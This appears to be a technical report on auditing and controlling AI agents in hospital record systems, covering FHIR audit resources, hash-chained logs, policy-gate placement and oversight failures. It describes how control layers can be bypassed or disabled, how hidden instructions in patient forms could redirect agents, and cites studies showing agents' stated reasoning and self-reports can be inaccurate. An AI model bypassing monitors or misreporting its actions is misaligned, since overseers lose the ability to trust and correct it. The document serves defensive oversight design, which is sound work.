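HIPAA's audit-control standard, a single sentence in eCFR's *§ 164.312 Technical safeguards*, requires hospitals and their contractors to have some means to "record and examine activity" in systems with electronic patient data. Another part of the Security Rule requires regular review of audit logs, access reports and security incident tracking reports, according to Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Security Regulations*. HHS's *Understanding the Importance of Audit Controls* (2017) explains that the rule doesn't specify what a log must contain or how often staff must review it. Each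 hospital must decide both from its own risk analysis, so a hospital could meet the standard with a log that is of little use for monitoring agents.

HHS describes three kinds of audit trail. An application trail records who opened, created, edited or deleted a record. A system-level trail records successful and failed log-ons, with the time and the device. A user trail records the commands a person gave and the files that person reached. If the medication agent works under the doctor's login, the application trail might contain this line for the discharge prescription:

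```
09:11  user 20417  CREATE  MedicationRequest/rx-9
```

An investigator can see from this line that somebody created a prescription under the doctor's account. The line doesn't show that an agent drafted the prescription, what task the agent was doing, which model version and prompt it used, or why the policy gate allowed the prescription. These gaps matter less when a person does the work, because the hospital can ask her what she was doing. If the hospital asks the agent, the model will write a new explanation, which may have little to do with what happened at 09:11.

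Some of an agent's work, such as messages to other agents and calls to outside tools, never reaches the EHR's log. Dhar, Singh and Manikonda (2026), in *From Single Chatbots to Governed Agent Ecosystems*, describe this traffic as invisible to compliance teams. They work for a company that proposes its own framework as the remedy, and they don't measure how common the problem is.

### AuditEvent and Provenance

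FHIR has two resources for this kind of record. An AuditEvent records events such as a read, a failed login, an access decision or a change of settings. A Provenance records how data reached its present form. HL7's *Resource AuditEvent*, part of the draft sixth release of FHIR, states that every system involved in an event should write its own AuditEvent, while the application that creates or updates the data prepares the Provenance. If the medication agent reads a note without creating or updating any data, there should be an AuditEvent but no Provenance.

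In both resources, "agent" means any participant, including people and organizations. An AI agent appears as a device. The table lists what an entry about an AI agent needs and where each item could go.

| What to record | AuditEvent | Provenance |
|---|---|---|
| The AI agent and its version | `agent.who`, which points to a Device | `agent.who`, which points to a Device |
| The person it acted for | A second `agent` | `agent.onBehalfOf` |
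| The task | `basedOn`, if the task exists in the record | `authorization`, for the broad purpose |
| The data it read | `entity.what` | `entity.what` |
| The data it wrote | `entity.what` | `target` |
| The prompt | No field of its own | `entity.what`, which points to a stored prompt |
| The policy gate's decision | `agent.policy` and `outcome` | `policy` only |
| A person's approval | A separate AuditEvent | A second `agent`, as verifier |
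| The token's scopes | None | None |
| The order in which agents delegated work | None | None |
| A trace number for the whole job | None | None |
| The agent's stated reasoning | None | None |

A hospital can still store the items that have no field of their own, because AuditEvent accepts extra name-value pairs. But two vendors will probably choose different names for the same item, so the hospital will have to translate between them.

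An AuditEvent entry also needs only a type, the time of recording, at least one participant and the system that reported the event. A vendor's entry can therefore be valid without identifying the patient. In release 4, which most US hospitals use, AuditEvent has no `patient` or `basedOn` field.

IHE, an organization that writes detailed instructions for using health data standards, fills some of these gaps. Its *Basic Audit Log Patterns (BALP)*, whose current version dates from October 2025, provides ready-made AuditEvents for creating, reading, updating, deleting and searching, some of which require the patient's identity. BALP also specifies which parts of an access token to copy into the log. A minimal entry contains only a few identifiers, so anyone investigating later has to look up the rest, while a comprehensive entry contains most of the useful details. The comprehensive form is safer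 for AI agents, since the hospital may have deleted an agent's registration by then.

Even the comprehensive form leaves out the token's scopes. To find out what the medication agent was allowed to do at 09:11, the hospital would also need the log of the server that issued the token.

### Marking what AI wrote

HL7's draft guide *AI Transparency on FHIR* requires a label with the code `AIAST` ("Artificial Intelligence asserted") on every resource that AI has influenced, even if AI filled in only one field. Software can also label the individual field. The label doesn't show how much the AI contributed or whether a clinician reviewed the result. Those details belong in a Provenance resource, which the guide leaves optional, so a missing Provenance resource doesn't mean that a person wrote the data.

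For the discharge prescription, a simplified Provenance might look like this once the doctor has approved it:

```
target:    MedicationRequest/rx-9
occurred:  09:11
reason:    AIAST
agent:     Device/medication-agent-4.2        (author)
agent:     Practitioner/discharging-doctor    (verifier)
entity:    MedicationRequest/order-7
entity:    DocumentReference/summary-3
entity:    DocumentReference/prompt-11
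```

The label could help with errors that spread through the chart. If the summary carries it, the medication agent's software can treat the dose there as a copy and look for the original. This requires the vendor to program the medication agent to do so and the summary agent's software to apply the label. HL7 makes the system that produces the data responsible for declaring that AI was involved, and the guide doesn't cover detecting unlabeled AI text.

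HL7 made the label mandatory after a ballot on an earlier version, and added a way to record the certainty of an AI system's inferences. The working build is numbered 1.0.0 but isn't an authorized publication.

For a hospital with several agents, the guide's most serious gap is that it doesn't cover how to record AI models that pass output to one another, or automatic checks on that output. An earlier draft listed calls between agents, tool calls through MCP and automatic checks among the things to record. Other standards won't fill the gap soon. *Understanding AI Standards in Health IT*, a US government page, describes identity and delegation for MCP as still evolving.

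Malte Sussdorff, a developer at the German company cognovis, records a chain of models with the existing resources. He uses the HL7 guide in two practices with about ten doctors, according to Health Samurai's *Agents on FHIR* (2026), notes from an online meeting that a health software vendor hosted. His software transcribes speech, replaces identifying details, extracts data for the record and waits for the doctor's approval. It saves the transcript as a separate resource with its own Provenance, so an investigator can check whether an error came from the transcription or the extraction. The notes don't include error rates for either step.

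### Linking entries with a trace number

IHE's patterns include a way to match log entries from different systems. If a web request carries an X-Request-Id identifier, both the agent's software and the EHR should record it. HL7 expects several systems to log the same event and considers the duplicates useful because a missing or conflicting entry can reveal a security problem. If the EHR has logged 12 reads by the medication agent and the agent's own log has 11, someone should investigate the discrepancy.

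An X-Request-Id identifies one request, although later activities that the request causes can record it too. A discharge involves many requests, so it also needs a trace number for the whole job. The hospital could issue one, say D-417, when the doctor starts the discharge. Each agent would write that number in every audit entry and pass it on whenever it calls another agent. Each entry would also have its own number and the number of the entry that led to it, if there was one.

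Passing a trace number between agents works when they call each other, but the medication agent never calls the summary agent. It opens a summary that the other agent wrote half an hour earlier, which doesn't pass a trace number along. Every audit entry should therefore list the exact version of each document the agent read, so an investigator can look up which entry created that version. The trace number is still useful because it narrows the search to one discharge.

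### Finding the agent that introduced the wrong dose

Here is a short log for trace D-417. In the chart, note-1 is the admission note, note-2 is the pharmacist's note with the full dosing schedule, and order-7 is the hospital's order for apixaban.

| Entry | Time | Who | Action | Data read | Data written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 08:40 | Summary agent 3.1 | Searches notes for "apixaban" | Titles of note-1 and note-2 | |
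| 2 | 08:41 | Summary agent 3.1 | Opens a note | note-1 | |
| 3 | 08:42 | Summary agent 3.1 | Drafts the summary | | summary-3: 10 mg twice a day |
| 4 | 08:50 | Doctor | Approves the summary | summary-3 | summary-3, now filed |
| 5 | 09:10 | Medication agent 4.2 | Opens the order and the summary | order-7, summary-3 | |
| 6 | 09:11 | Medication agent 4.2 | Drafts the prescription; the gate's dose-range rule allows it | | rx-9: 10 mg twice a day for 30 days |
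| 7 | 09:30 | Doctor | Approves the prescription | rx-9 | rx-9, now active |
| 8 | 09:32 | Authorization agent 2.0 | Sends a request to the insurer | rx-9 | request-4: 10 mg twice a day |

An investigator would start from the wrong dose and work backwards:

1. The authorization agent read only rx-9, so it repeated a dose that was already wrong.
2. Before drafting rx-9, the medication agent opened order-7 and summary-3. The order was right for the patient's days in hospital.
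3. Before drafting summary-3, the summary agent opened only note-1, which gives the starting dose.
4. The search in entry 1 had also found note-2, but neither agent opened it.

The summary agent therefore introduced the outdated dose in entry 3. The medication agent then made the error dangerous by extending that dose to 30 days without looking for a schedule. The doctor approved both documents, and the log has no record of her opening note-2 either.

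Entry 1 shows that the policy gate did not narrow the search to exclude note-2. If it had, the fault would lie with the gate's rule and not with the summary agent. The gate should therefore log each search both as the agent sent it and as it ran. Tallam lists six things a gate might do besides allowing or denying a request: pause, escalate, narrow, modify, defer or roll back. An AuditEvent's outcome shows only whether an event succeeded or failed, so a hospital has to use the extra details to record which action the gate took.

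The hospital also has to find other patients with the same problem. The people behind the HL7 guide gave this as one of its main uses, since a model or prompt may turn out to be faulty months after it has written to the record. Two searches would help here:

```
Provenance?agent=Device/summary-agent-3.1
Provenance?entity=DocumentReference/summary-3
```

The first search finds everything this version of the summary agent wrote, and the second finds everything other agents produced from this patient's summary. Both depend on a Provenance that the guide doesn't require, so a hospital that wants to run them should require one in its contracts.

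### Detecting changes to the log

Somebody who wants to hide a mistake may try to change the log. HHS warns that hackers and malicious insiders can cover their tracks if a hospital doesn't protect its audit trails. A hash chain makes such changes detectable. It relies on a hash function, which turns any text into a short code of fixed length. Changing even one character of the text gives a completely different code. Each entry gets a code that depends on its own text and on the code before it:

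hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the text of entry i, hᵢ is its code, H is the hash function (often SHA-256) and ‖ means joining the two pieces before applying H. The chain starts from an agreed value, h₀.

Suppose somebody edits entry 2 so that the summary agent appears to have opened the pharmacist's note. The stored h₂ no longer matches the entry. To hide this, they would have to recalculate all seven codes from h₂ to h₈. Anyone with full control of the log can do that in a moment, so the hospital should regularly send the latest code to somebody who can't change the log, such as an outside auditor. An auditor who already has h₈ can detect the edit because the recalculated chain ends in a different code.

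A hash chain can't prove that an entry was true when the software wrote it. If the medication agent runs on release 4.3 but its software records 4.2, the chain will preserve the error. The chain also can't reveal an action that nobody logged. Somebody could remove the newest entries without detection if the auditor hasn't yet received a code that covers them. Proving who wrote an entry requires a digital signature.

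In Tallam's test implementation, the tamper evidence worked as designed, but the test didn't use hospital logs. Xie and colleagues found proposals for cryptographically secured logs and for blockchains, which are hash chains with copies at several organizations. For a single hospital, regularly sending the latest code to one outside party probably gives most of the protection for much less work.

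### Alerts, unusual access and patient requests

HHS advises hospitals to review their audit trails during live operation as well as after incidents. Some patterns, such as an entry from a retired agent, a write with no decision from the policy gate, or a read that the EHR logged but the agent didn't, warrant an immediate alert because they should never occur. These alerts should produce fewer false alarms than a checker that judges clinical content, though delayed or lost log entries will still cause some.

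Unusual access is harder to detect. To catch staff who snoop, hospitals can look for access at odd hours, large numbers of records, or patients who share the employee's surname or address. The first two signs are nearly useless for a bed agent that reads every ward's records all night. Comparing each read with the agent's task works better. The medication agent should open only the charts of patients with a discharge in progress, so a single chart outside that group is suspicious. This check won't catch an agent that reads too much about the right patient, so the hospital could also compare the number of notes the agent opens per discharge with its usual number.

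Patients may also ask who has seen or received their data. IHE has a pattern for recording disclosures that covers who released what data, about which patient, to whom, when and why. In the US, HIPAA gives patients the right to an accounting of some disclosures from the previous six years, but not those for treatment, payment or the hospital's own operations. In the discharge example, the authorization agent's request to the insurer concerns payment, so the patient wouldn't find it in that accounting. The hospital could still choose to tell her, but it should first remove details that reveal too much about others, such as the names of staff who may need protection.

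### Storage and patient data in the logs

The log entries themselves take up little space. Suppose a hospital's agents perform 10,000 actions a day, and the agent, the policy gate and the EHR each write an entry of two kilobytes. That comes to 60 megabytes a day, or about 22 gigabytes a year. If the hospital also saves 100 kilobytes of prompt and chart text for each action, it will need another 365 gigabytes a year, which is still cheap to store.

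Searches that cover many patients can produce far more entries. In FHIR Chat's *AuditEvent for Patient* (2019), HL7 contributors discussed logging only the search itself, since an investigator can repeat it later to recreate the results. That doesn't work well when a patient asks who has seen her data, so some uses need a separate entry for every patient in the results. If a bed agent checks all 800 beds of a full hospital every five minutes, its 288 daily searches produce 230,400 entries. At two kilobytes each, they add up to about 168 gigabytes a year. The hospital could reduce this by having the agent search only for beds whose status has changed.

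The greater drawback of an audit trail is the risk to privacy. HL7 describes audit records as very sensitive and wants hospitals to restrict access to them tightly. Even without any clinical text, an entry can reveal that a patient has been to a psychiatric clinic. Saved prompts are riskier because they may contain large parts of the chart. An agent that can't open an old psychiatric note in the record might find a copy of it in the logs.

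A hospital can avoid most of these copies by logging references instead of text. A reference such as "note-1, version 2" is enough if the EHR keeps old versions. The log needs to include copies only of material that may disappear, such as an insurer's web page. If the hospital keeps the full prompts, they belong in a separate store that no agent can read.

Deleting logs early would also reduce the risk, but an error may come to light long after the event, as the Medicare portal incident did. One compromise is to delete the saved text after a few months and keep the entries for years. The hospital has to plan for this when it sets up the hash chain. If each entry contains a hash of the saved text instead of the text itself, staff can delete the text without breaking the chain.

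### Whether an agent's stated reasoning is evidence

Many agents write out their reasoning before they act. A hospital that saves this text has a useful clue to why an agent acted, but not proof. In the discharge example, the medication agent might have written that the summary confirmed the dose even if the summary didn't affect what the agent did.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton et al., 2025) tested how often a model's written reasoning leaves out something that influenced its answer. Models were given multiple-choice questions with a hint about the answer, and the study looked at cases in which the hint changed the model's choice. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both models date from early 2025, and the questions weren't about patients' records, so the rates may be quite different for today's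 clinical agents. Still, if an agent's reasoning doesn't mention an influence, a hospital can't assume there was none.

An agent's account of its own actions can be wrong too, as some agents' accounts were in *PatientAgentBench*. The hospital should therefore trust the EHR's entries over the agent's text when determining what the agent did.

Messages between agents are somewhat better evidence than private reasoning. Xie and colleagues describe a proposal to record these messages in ordinary language, so that people can read them as an audit trail. A saved message shows what the receiving agent was told, even if it doesn't show why the sender wrote it.

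To find out whether the summary influenced the prescription, the hospital can run the medication agent again on a copy of the chart, with and without the summary. It needs several runs of each, because the agent may give different answers to the same input. If the agent prescribes 10 mg for 30 days in nine of ten runs with the summary but only two of ten without it, the summary very probably contributed to the error, whatever the agent wrote at the time. The test must use the same model version, the same prompt and the chart as it stood at 09:10, so the hospital can run it only if the log identifies all three and the vendor still offers that version.

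## Where to place the oversight layer

The audit trail shows only afterwards that the summary agent introduced the wrong apixaban dose. To stop such an error in time, the policy gate has to sit between the agent and the record. The gate can check only the actions that pass through it, so even a perfect rule about apixaban won't catch a wrong dose in a prescription that reaches the record by another route.

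### Five routes to the record

Suppose the medication agent wants to create its draft prescription for 10 mg twice a day for 30 days. The request could take any of these routes:

```
Inside the EHR:        agent → EHR's own checks → record
Hospital gateway:      agent → gateway → EHR → record
Central orchestrator:  orchestrator → agent → orchestrator → record
Beside each agent:     agent → local checker → EHR → record
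Management platform:   agent → EHR → record, then logs → platform
```

The EHR vendor can build the checks into the record system. The request has to go there anyway, so the delay is small, and the EHR already holds the coded orders and start dates that an apixaban rule needs. But the EHR can't check anything that never reaches it, such as a message from the authorization agent to the medication agent or a form on an insurer's website.

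A gateway is a separate server, run by the hospital, that receives requests from all agents, applies the hospital's rules and forwards the requests that pass. It can cover requests to the scheduling system and the insurer as well as the EHR. It works only if the hospital blocks every route around it. If the EHR still accepts the medication agent's token from any address, the vendor can bypass the gateway, perhaps to fix a slow response. The gateway also does not cover agents that run inside the EHR or agents that use the ordinary screens under a doctor's login.

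A central orchestrator assigns tasks to agents and collects their results. It can order the work, for example by having the medication agent finish before the summary agent starts. It has less control once an agent has received a task. An agent with its own access token can write to the record without going back to the orchestrator. A doctor who opens the medication agent from a chart also starts a task the orchestrator never assigned.

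Enforcement beside each agent uses a small checking program on the same machine, and every checker applies the same policies. The checker can access more of the agent's work than the EHR can, including its plan and its messages to other agents. It could hold the apixaban draft because the agent never opened the pharmacist's note. However, a hospital can install the checker only on machines it controls. If the vendor runs the agent in its own data center, the hospital has to trust the vendor to install the checker and not tamper with it.

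A management platform collects logs and raises alerts after the agents have acted. It suits problems that take weeks to show, such as a slow rise in errors. If the hospital connects it to the system that issues credentials, the platform can also suspend an agent, but too late to prevent the action that triggered the alert.

### How the placements compare

These answers follow from the routes, and real products will vary.

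| Placement | What can bypass it | Can it stop an action? | Added delay | When it fails | Who can change its rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the EHR | Messages between agents; systems outside the EHR | Yes | Very little | Agents often lose access along with everyone else | The EHR vendor, and the hospital within the vendor's settings |
| Hospital gateway | Agents inside the EHR; direct connections left open | Yes | Milliseconds for rules, seconds for a supervisor agent | All agents stop, or all go unchecked | The hospital |
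| Central orchestrator | Tasks it didn't assign; requests sent with an agent's own token | It can withhold a task or hold a result | Seconds, if it uses a language model | No new tasks start, and some stay half done | Whoever runs the orchestrator |
| Beside each agent | Agents without the checker | Yes | Under a millisecond for simple rules | One agent stops while the others continue | The policy team, and anyone who controls the agent's machine |
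| Management platform | Anything missing from the logs | No, it only reports | None | Work continues unwatched | The platform's administrators |

A hospital can place oversight in more than one layer. The EHR or the gateway makes sense for rules about hard-to-undo actions, because rules placed there apply even to agents the hospital doesn't know about. The orchestrator can sequence tasks, and the platform can monitor for drift.

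Combining oversight locations creates a new problem if each system has its own rules. Suppose the EHR allows the high apixaban dose for seven days and the gateway allows it for ten. Staff will struggle to work out why one prescription passed and another didn't. Each system also has only part of the data, so none may detect a harmful combination of permitted steps.

### The five-plane architecture

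Tallam proposes making each decision once and enforcing it in several places. In the five-plane architecture, the reasoning plane makes the decision, and the other four carry it out with equipment that most large organizations already own. The reasoning plane runs beside the agent, so checks don't have to cross the network.

One of the worked cases is a clinical documentation agent. It summarizes a patient's record, drafts notes, retrieves earlier results and prepares referral letters. It has connections to the EHR, the imaging store and the referral network. If a clinician asks for a summary of one patient's cardiology history, the planes could divide the work like this:

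| Plane | General job | In this case |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Decide on each action, given who delegated it, the agent's plan and its earlier actions | Allow the summary, but only from relevant records |
| Network | Control which systems the agent can contact | Allow the EHR and the imaging store |
| Identity | Issue short-lived credentials | Issue one that covers only this task |
| Endpoint | Check the machine on which the agent runs | Refuse if the machine lacks the approved settings |
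| Data | Limit what a search can return | Leave out other patients and unrelated records |

Tallam's account of the case focuses on the narrower search and the narrower permission, so the network and endpoint rows extend it.

The reasoning plane sends its instructions to the other four planes at once, and each reports whether it succeeded. If a plane that must respond before the action can't carry out its part, the action doesn't go ahead. For less sensitive actions, the hospital can let a slow plane finish later and reverse the action if that plane fails. This doesn't work for actions that can't be reversed, such as sending a referral letter outside the hospital.

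The architecture can intervene at seven points: when the agent forms a plan, retrieves data, chooses a tool, fills in the details of a request, sends it, or receives the answer, and when the system seals the log entry. Checking the plan is the most valuable because it can reveal a harmful combination of steps before any of them happens. But Tallam notes that few agent systems expose the plan to outside software, while all of them expose the point where the agent sends a request. A hospital that adopted the design today might therefore get only one of the seven checkpoints. The suggested path is to start with that one and add the others as vendors make them available.

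In the documentation case, the main dangers are access to too much of the record, hidden instructions in patients' forms or messages, and a log too poor to reconstruct events. The design blocks the effect of hidden instructions rather than trying to recognize them. If an intake form contains an instruction to send the chart to an outside address, the agent lacks permission to do so, even if it tries to comply.

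This defense does not block harmful actions that the agent is permitted to take. If a form led the agent to put a false allergy in a draft note, the defense would not stop it, because drafting notes is the agent's job. The wrong apixaban dose would also pass unless the hospital added clinical rules to the reasoning plane. Tallam says explicitly that the architecture governs what agents may do and leaves the accuracy of their work to others.

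Only the decision software has been built, including the handling of delegated permissions and the log. In Tallam's test with a simulated agent and simulated planes, it rejected all 5,000 attempts to pass on more authority than the sender had. Each decision takes only millionths of a second, so any significant delay would come from the simulated parts. Tallam expects issuing a credential to take tens of milliseconds, a live check of the machine up to hundreds of milliseconds, and a detailed check of individual records possibly seconds.

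Tallam also replayed some attacks from the worked cases. When an agent read confidential material and then tried to send a message outside, the software removed its permission to send. It also refused a write by an agent that had received only limited authority. The replay didn't include hidden instructions or overly broad access, the two attacks that matter most in the clinical case, so the argument for that case remains untested.

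Several parts of the design are only proposals. No existing policy language can express everything the reasoning plane needs, and nobody has yet connected the software to working planes. For a full trial, Tallam suggests starting from AgentDojo, a public benchmark with 97 tasks and 629 security tests in settings such as email, banking and travel. A hospital would also want tests with patient records. Oversight may reduce the number of tasks agents complete. An agent using CaMeL, a related defense for single agents, completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an agent with no defense.

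### The hospital pattern catalogue

Dhar and colleagues put more of the control in a central orchestrator. Their catalogue sorts hospital agents into five roles:

- conversational agents answer questions and summarize records
- workflow agents move a case from one step to the next, such as from triage to a bed
- reconciliation agents compare notes, billing codes and claims
- auditing agents examine access logs and missed deadlines
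- decision-support agents recommend care but may not act alone when the risk is high

A request would take this route:

1. The hospital's record system reports an event, such as a patient's arrival or a billing review before discharge.
2. The orchestrator selects the type of agent and finds the task's risk tier: low, medium, high or safety-critical.
3. A policy engine considers the user's role, the purpose, the jurisdiction and the tier. It then allows or refuses access to patient data.
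4. The agent does the task, using tools that MCP servers offer inside the hospital's private network.
5. Staff see the result along with its tier, and must review it if the tier is high or safety-critical.
6. The orchestrator logs the data access, the tools used and the policy decision.

The MCP servers keep the agent from connecting to the EHR directly. They could also enforce their own limits. For example, if a server offers a tool for drafting prescriptions but none for activating them, the agent cannot request activation.

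The published rules assign tiers mostly by type of task:

| Task | Normal tier | Tier if the task misses its time target |
|---|---|---|
| Triage, giving medicines, or any task in emergency or intensive care | High | Safety-critical |
| Imaging reports and bed assignment | Medium | High |
| Clinical notes, coding and insurance claims | Medium | Medium |
| Everything else | Low | Low |

These rules fit the discharge example badly. The discharge summary counts as a clinical note, so it gets a medium tier and needs no human review unless it is late, which means the outdated dose could enter the chart unseen. The discharge prescription isn't on the list, so it falls into the low tier by default unless the hospital classes it with giving medicines. It would be safer to treat any unlisted task as high risk until somebody has classified it. Lateness is also an awkward test, because the policy engine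 needs the tier before the task starts.

A separate score ranks patients at triage, and it seems to contain a mistake. It adds 0.08 × (22 − breaths per minute), so the score falls as a patient breathes faster, even though the same paper treats more than 20 breaths a minute as a warning sign. Someone taking 30 breaths a minute gets 1.28 points less than someone taking 14, which outweighs the 1.2 points added for two chronic conditions. The damage is limited because mandatory review depends on a separate high-risk label. But a central engine would apply an error like this to every patient, so clinicians need to check its formulas before it is used.

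Dhar and colleagues wrote the orchestrator, the agents and a component named SimplePolicyEngine in Python. They used 12,369 triage records and 98,952 workflow records derived from Synthea, a program that generates fictional patients. A conventional statistical model identified high-risk patients best, but agents built on language models came close and responded faster under load. Adding the risk tiers didn't make the predictions worse.

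Those results measure predictions and speed, not how often the policy engine stops a harmful request or wrongly blocks a good one. It is also unclear whether the MCP servers have ever run, because the paper describes how they "would function" in production but elsewhere writes about them in the past tense. A hospital should ask for a demonstration before treating the servers as finished.

### How an orchestrator settles conflicts

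An orchestrator can also keep agents with different goals from working against each other. The lifecycle framework by Prakash and colleagues gives clinical outcomes priority over administrative costs, which is why a discharge-planning agent can't override an unresolved medication-safety objection. In the discharge example, the orchestrator could apply that rule like this:

```
IF   action = mark bed as free
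AND  this patient has an open medication-safety objection
THEN hold the action and alert the ward pharmacist
```

At 10:40, the medication agent finds two different apixaban schedules and files an objection. At 11:00, the bed agent asks to mark the bed as free. The orchestrator finds the objection, holds the request and alerts the pharmacist. At 11:20, the pharmacist confirms the schedule and closes the objection. The orchestrator then has the bed agent check again that the patient is ready, because something else may have changed in those 20 minutes.

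Only a person with clinical authority should be able to close an agent's objection, because otherwise the bed agent might learn to get the medication agent to withdraw it. An unanswered objection should go to a more senior person rather than expire. The orchestrator also has to detect when agents are waiting for each other. If the medication agent needs a confirmed discharge time and the bed agent needs a finished prescription, neither will proceed.

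A ranking can't settle every disagreement between agents. One agent may recommend a full dose of an anticoagulant to prevent clots while another recommends a lower dose because of the patient's kidneys. Both recommendations are meant to protect the patient, so the orchestrator has to send the question to a doctor. Prakash and colleagues accept that a person needs to resolve clinical disagreements like this.

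The rule also works only if someone objects. In the original error, the medication agent found that the order and the summary matched, so it had no reason to object. The orchestrator would have released the bed on time and sent the patient home with the wrong prescription.

Prakash and colleagues assumed in their simulation that each agent has a 3% chance of a conflict each month, so their results don't show how common these conflicts would be. With 22 agents, that rate comes to about two conflicts every three months. In a hospital that discharges dozens of patients a day, the bed and medication agents would probably conflict more often than that.

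### Whether orchestration helps as work grows

There is better evidence that an orchestrator helps with a heavy workload. In *Orchestrated multi agents sustain accuracy under clinical-scale workloads compared to a single agent* (Klang, Omar and colleagues, 2025), a team at Mount Sinai compared a single agent handling a mixed batch of tasks with an orchestrator that gave each task to a separate worker agent. The tasks were finding information, extracting data and calculating doses, in batches of 5 to 80.

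| Tasks in the batch | Accuracy with an orchestrator | Accuracy with a single agent |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90.6% | 73.1% |
| 80 | 65.3% | 16.6% |

With 80 tasks, the orchestrated system got about 52 right and the single agent about 13. The orchestrated system also used up to 65 times fewer tokens, the units of text that language models process and vendors usually charge for.

The researchers attribute the result to each worker seeing only its own task, which kept the tasks from interfering with one another. A hospital might get much of that benefit by giving a single agent one task at a time. The study also provides little evidence about oversight, because the workers didn't check each other's work or settle disputes. An accuracy of 65% is far too low for calculating doses without another check.

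Prakash and colleagues cite research in which small teams of specialized agents outperformed a single agent on the same task, but teams of more than four or five could do worse because of the effort of coordinating them. They also estimate that the work of governing agents centrally grows with the number of agents to the power of 1.3, so doubling the agents would multiply the work by about 2.5.

The paper's example doesn't quite fit that estimate. The paper puts the large hospital's burden at roughly four times the small one's. But by the end of the simulation, the large hospital has around 40 agents and the small one has nine or ten, so by that estimate its burden should be six or seven times as great.

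### When the oversight layer fails

When a central oversight layer fails, every agent that depends on it is exposed. Prakash and colleagues simulated this by giving the layer a 0.5% chance of partial failure each month. A failure cut problem detection by 70%, and incidents rose about 2.8-fold.

At a failure rate of 0.5% a month, only about 3% of the six-month runs would include a failure (1 − 0.995⁶), so failures barely affect the framework's overall results. The paper recommends trying rates from 0.1% to 2% but gives results only for 0.5%. It also assumes that the oversight layer keeps running with weaker checks when it fails, so it doesn't measure the effect of stopping work.

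An oversight layer will fail more often if it needs many parts to work. A gateway that works 99.9% of the time is down for about 43 minutes a month. If an action needs all five of Tallam's planes, and each independently works 99.9% of the time, at least one will be down for about 3.6 hours a month. A second copy of each part would help when a machine breaks, but not when both copies load the same faulty rule.

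The hospital has to decide in advance what happens to agents' requests during an outage. A system that **fails closed** blocks them all, and one that **fails open** lets them all through. Tallam makes failing closed the default. In the earlier example, agents attempt 10,000 actions a day, of which 50 would cause harm. At that rate, failing closed during a four-hour outage would block about 1,667 actions to stop about eight harmful ones.

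- If the layer fails open, seven or eight harmful actions go through that the checker would normally have caught.
- If it fails closed, it stops all eight, but about 1,660 harmless actions have to wait.

Failing open during a 43-minute outage would let through only one or two extra harmful actions, compared with the roughly 150 a month that the same checker misses when it is working normally. But harmful actions vary widely in severity, and the one that gets through might be an active prescription. An attacker could also cause an outage on purpose to get past the checks.

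Blocking has its own clinical risks. Doctors can still use the EHR themselves if only the agents' route is down, but a ward that relies on agents for discharges may not have enough staff to handle them by hand. Patients then wait longer for beds, test results and messages.

A better plan is to decide for each kind of action:

| Action | During an outage |
|---|---|
| Read the chart to prepare a draft | Continue for a limited time under the last known permissions |
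| Draft a prescription | Continue, but keep the draft from approval until the rules have checked it |
| Activate a prescription | The doctor enters it by hand |
| Mark a bed as free | The ward nurse does it by hand |
| Send notes to the insurer | Wait |

Letting agents continue to read and draft during an outage requires a simpler check that still works, such as the scopes in the EHR or a local checker with a copy of the latest policies. The copy needs an expiry time, because an agent that lost a permission during the outage could otherwise keep using it. Access tokens also limit how long agents can continue. If the server that issues them is down, an unattended agent with a five-minute token will stop within five minutes, even if the plan allows it to keep working.

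Restarting can cause new errors. A request that has waited four hours may no longer suit the patient, so agents should reread the chart before resubmitting anything. An agent may also have placed an order just before the connection failed and never received confirmation. If it tries again, it may duplicate the order. Giving each request a unique number lets the record system recognize the repeat and ignore it.

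The oversight layer can also fail while it appears to work. If somebody changes the limit in the apixaban rule from 7 days to 70, the gate will approve the wrong prescription within milliseconds and log the approval correctly. Tallam points out that an attacker who controls the reasoning plane controls every decision. Tallam proposes rerunning logged decisions against the recorded policy, which can expose mismatches if the attacker can't also alter the log. This wouldn't expose the 70-day limit, because the decision matches the rule. To catch that, the hospital needs a pharmacist to approve each change to a drug rule, and a test that runs the new rule on old prescriptions, including known errors, before the rule reaches every agent at once.

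## One vendor or several

A hospital with a gateway and a good rule about apixaban may still be unable to apply the rule if the medication agent's vendor won't send the agent's requests through the gateway. Control over agents therefore depends partly on who supplies them. In the discharge example, the hospital could get all four agents from its EHR vendor, or it could get the summary and bed agents from that vendor, the medication agent from a pharmacy software company, and the authorization agent from a third firm.

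### The case for one vendor

If the EHR vendor supplies everything, the agents can use the record system's existing accounts and permissions, so nobody has to match the doctor's login to an account in a second system. All the agents can write to one log, with one clock and one set of names, so an investigator can trace the wrong apixaban dose without asking another company for data. The vendor can also make its bed agent wait for its medication agent without negotiating with a competitor.

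With a single vendor, the hospital also has only one company to call. If the bed agent frees a bed too early at 11 p.m., the vendor can't blame another company's product.

One vendor can handle some tasks from start to finish. TechTarget's *Epic doubles down on AI growth with rapid capability expansion* describes an Epic tool that reads chest X-ray reports. When a report recommends a follow-up, the tool can add the finding to the patient's record and schedule the appointment. With separate vendors, a hospital would have to connect a report reader to a scheduling agent and, whenever a patient missed a scan, find out which one had failed.

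### The case for several

"One vendor just does not make sense," Matthew Anderson, chief medical information officer at HonorHealth, said in TechTarget's *Balancing health AI management with growing vendor sprawl*. In his view, Epic can't supply every tool for every specialty. Joseph Sanford, chief clinical informatics officer at the University of Arkansas for Medical Sciences, would start with the products a hospital has already paid for. But he would look elsewhere if the EHR vendor would take three years to deliver something the hospital needed in six months.

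Rush, the Chicago health system, combined the two approaches in billing. It started with Epic and added specialist products where Epic had nothing ready. Its chief information officer told the panel covered by Becker's Hospital Review that this had been Rush's most successful AI deployment.

The best reason to use a second vendor for oversight is independence. A company that sells only the supervisor agent loses nothing by reporting a fault in another vendor's medication agent. Its supervisor is also less likely to make the same mistakes as the medication agent.

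Each additional vendor also adds a silo that can fail, according to Anderson, who noted that a tool doesn't help much if it speeds up one step but makes the next one worse.

### What technology leaders say they want

The same TechTarget article gives results from a survey, carried out in 2026, in which over 60 technology leaders from medium-sized and large health systems took part:

| Finding | Share |
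|---|---|
| Vendor management and integration is a top obstacle to AI projects | 69% |
| Would prefer a single AI partner | 72% |
| Dependence on the EHR vendor's AI roadmap holds them back | 74% |
| Spend 11–25% of their IT capacity on managing, integrating and implementing vendors' products | 51% |
| Have enough IT resources to keep up this oversight | 4% |

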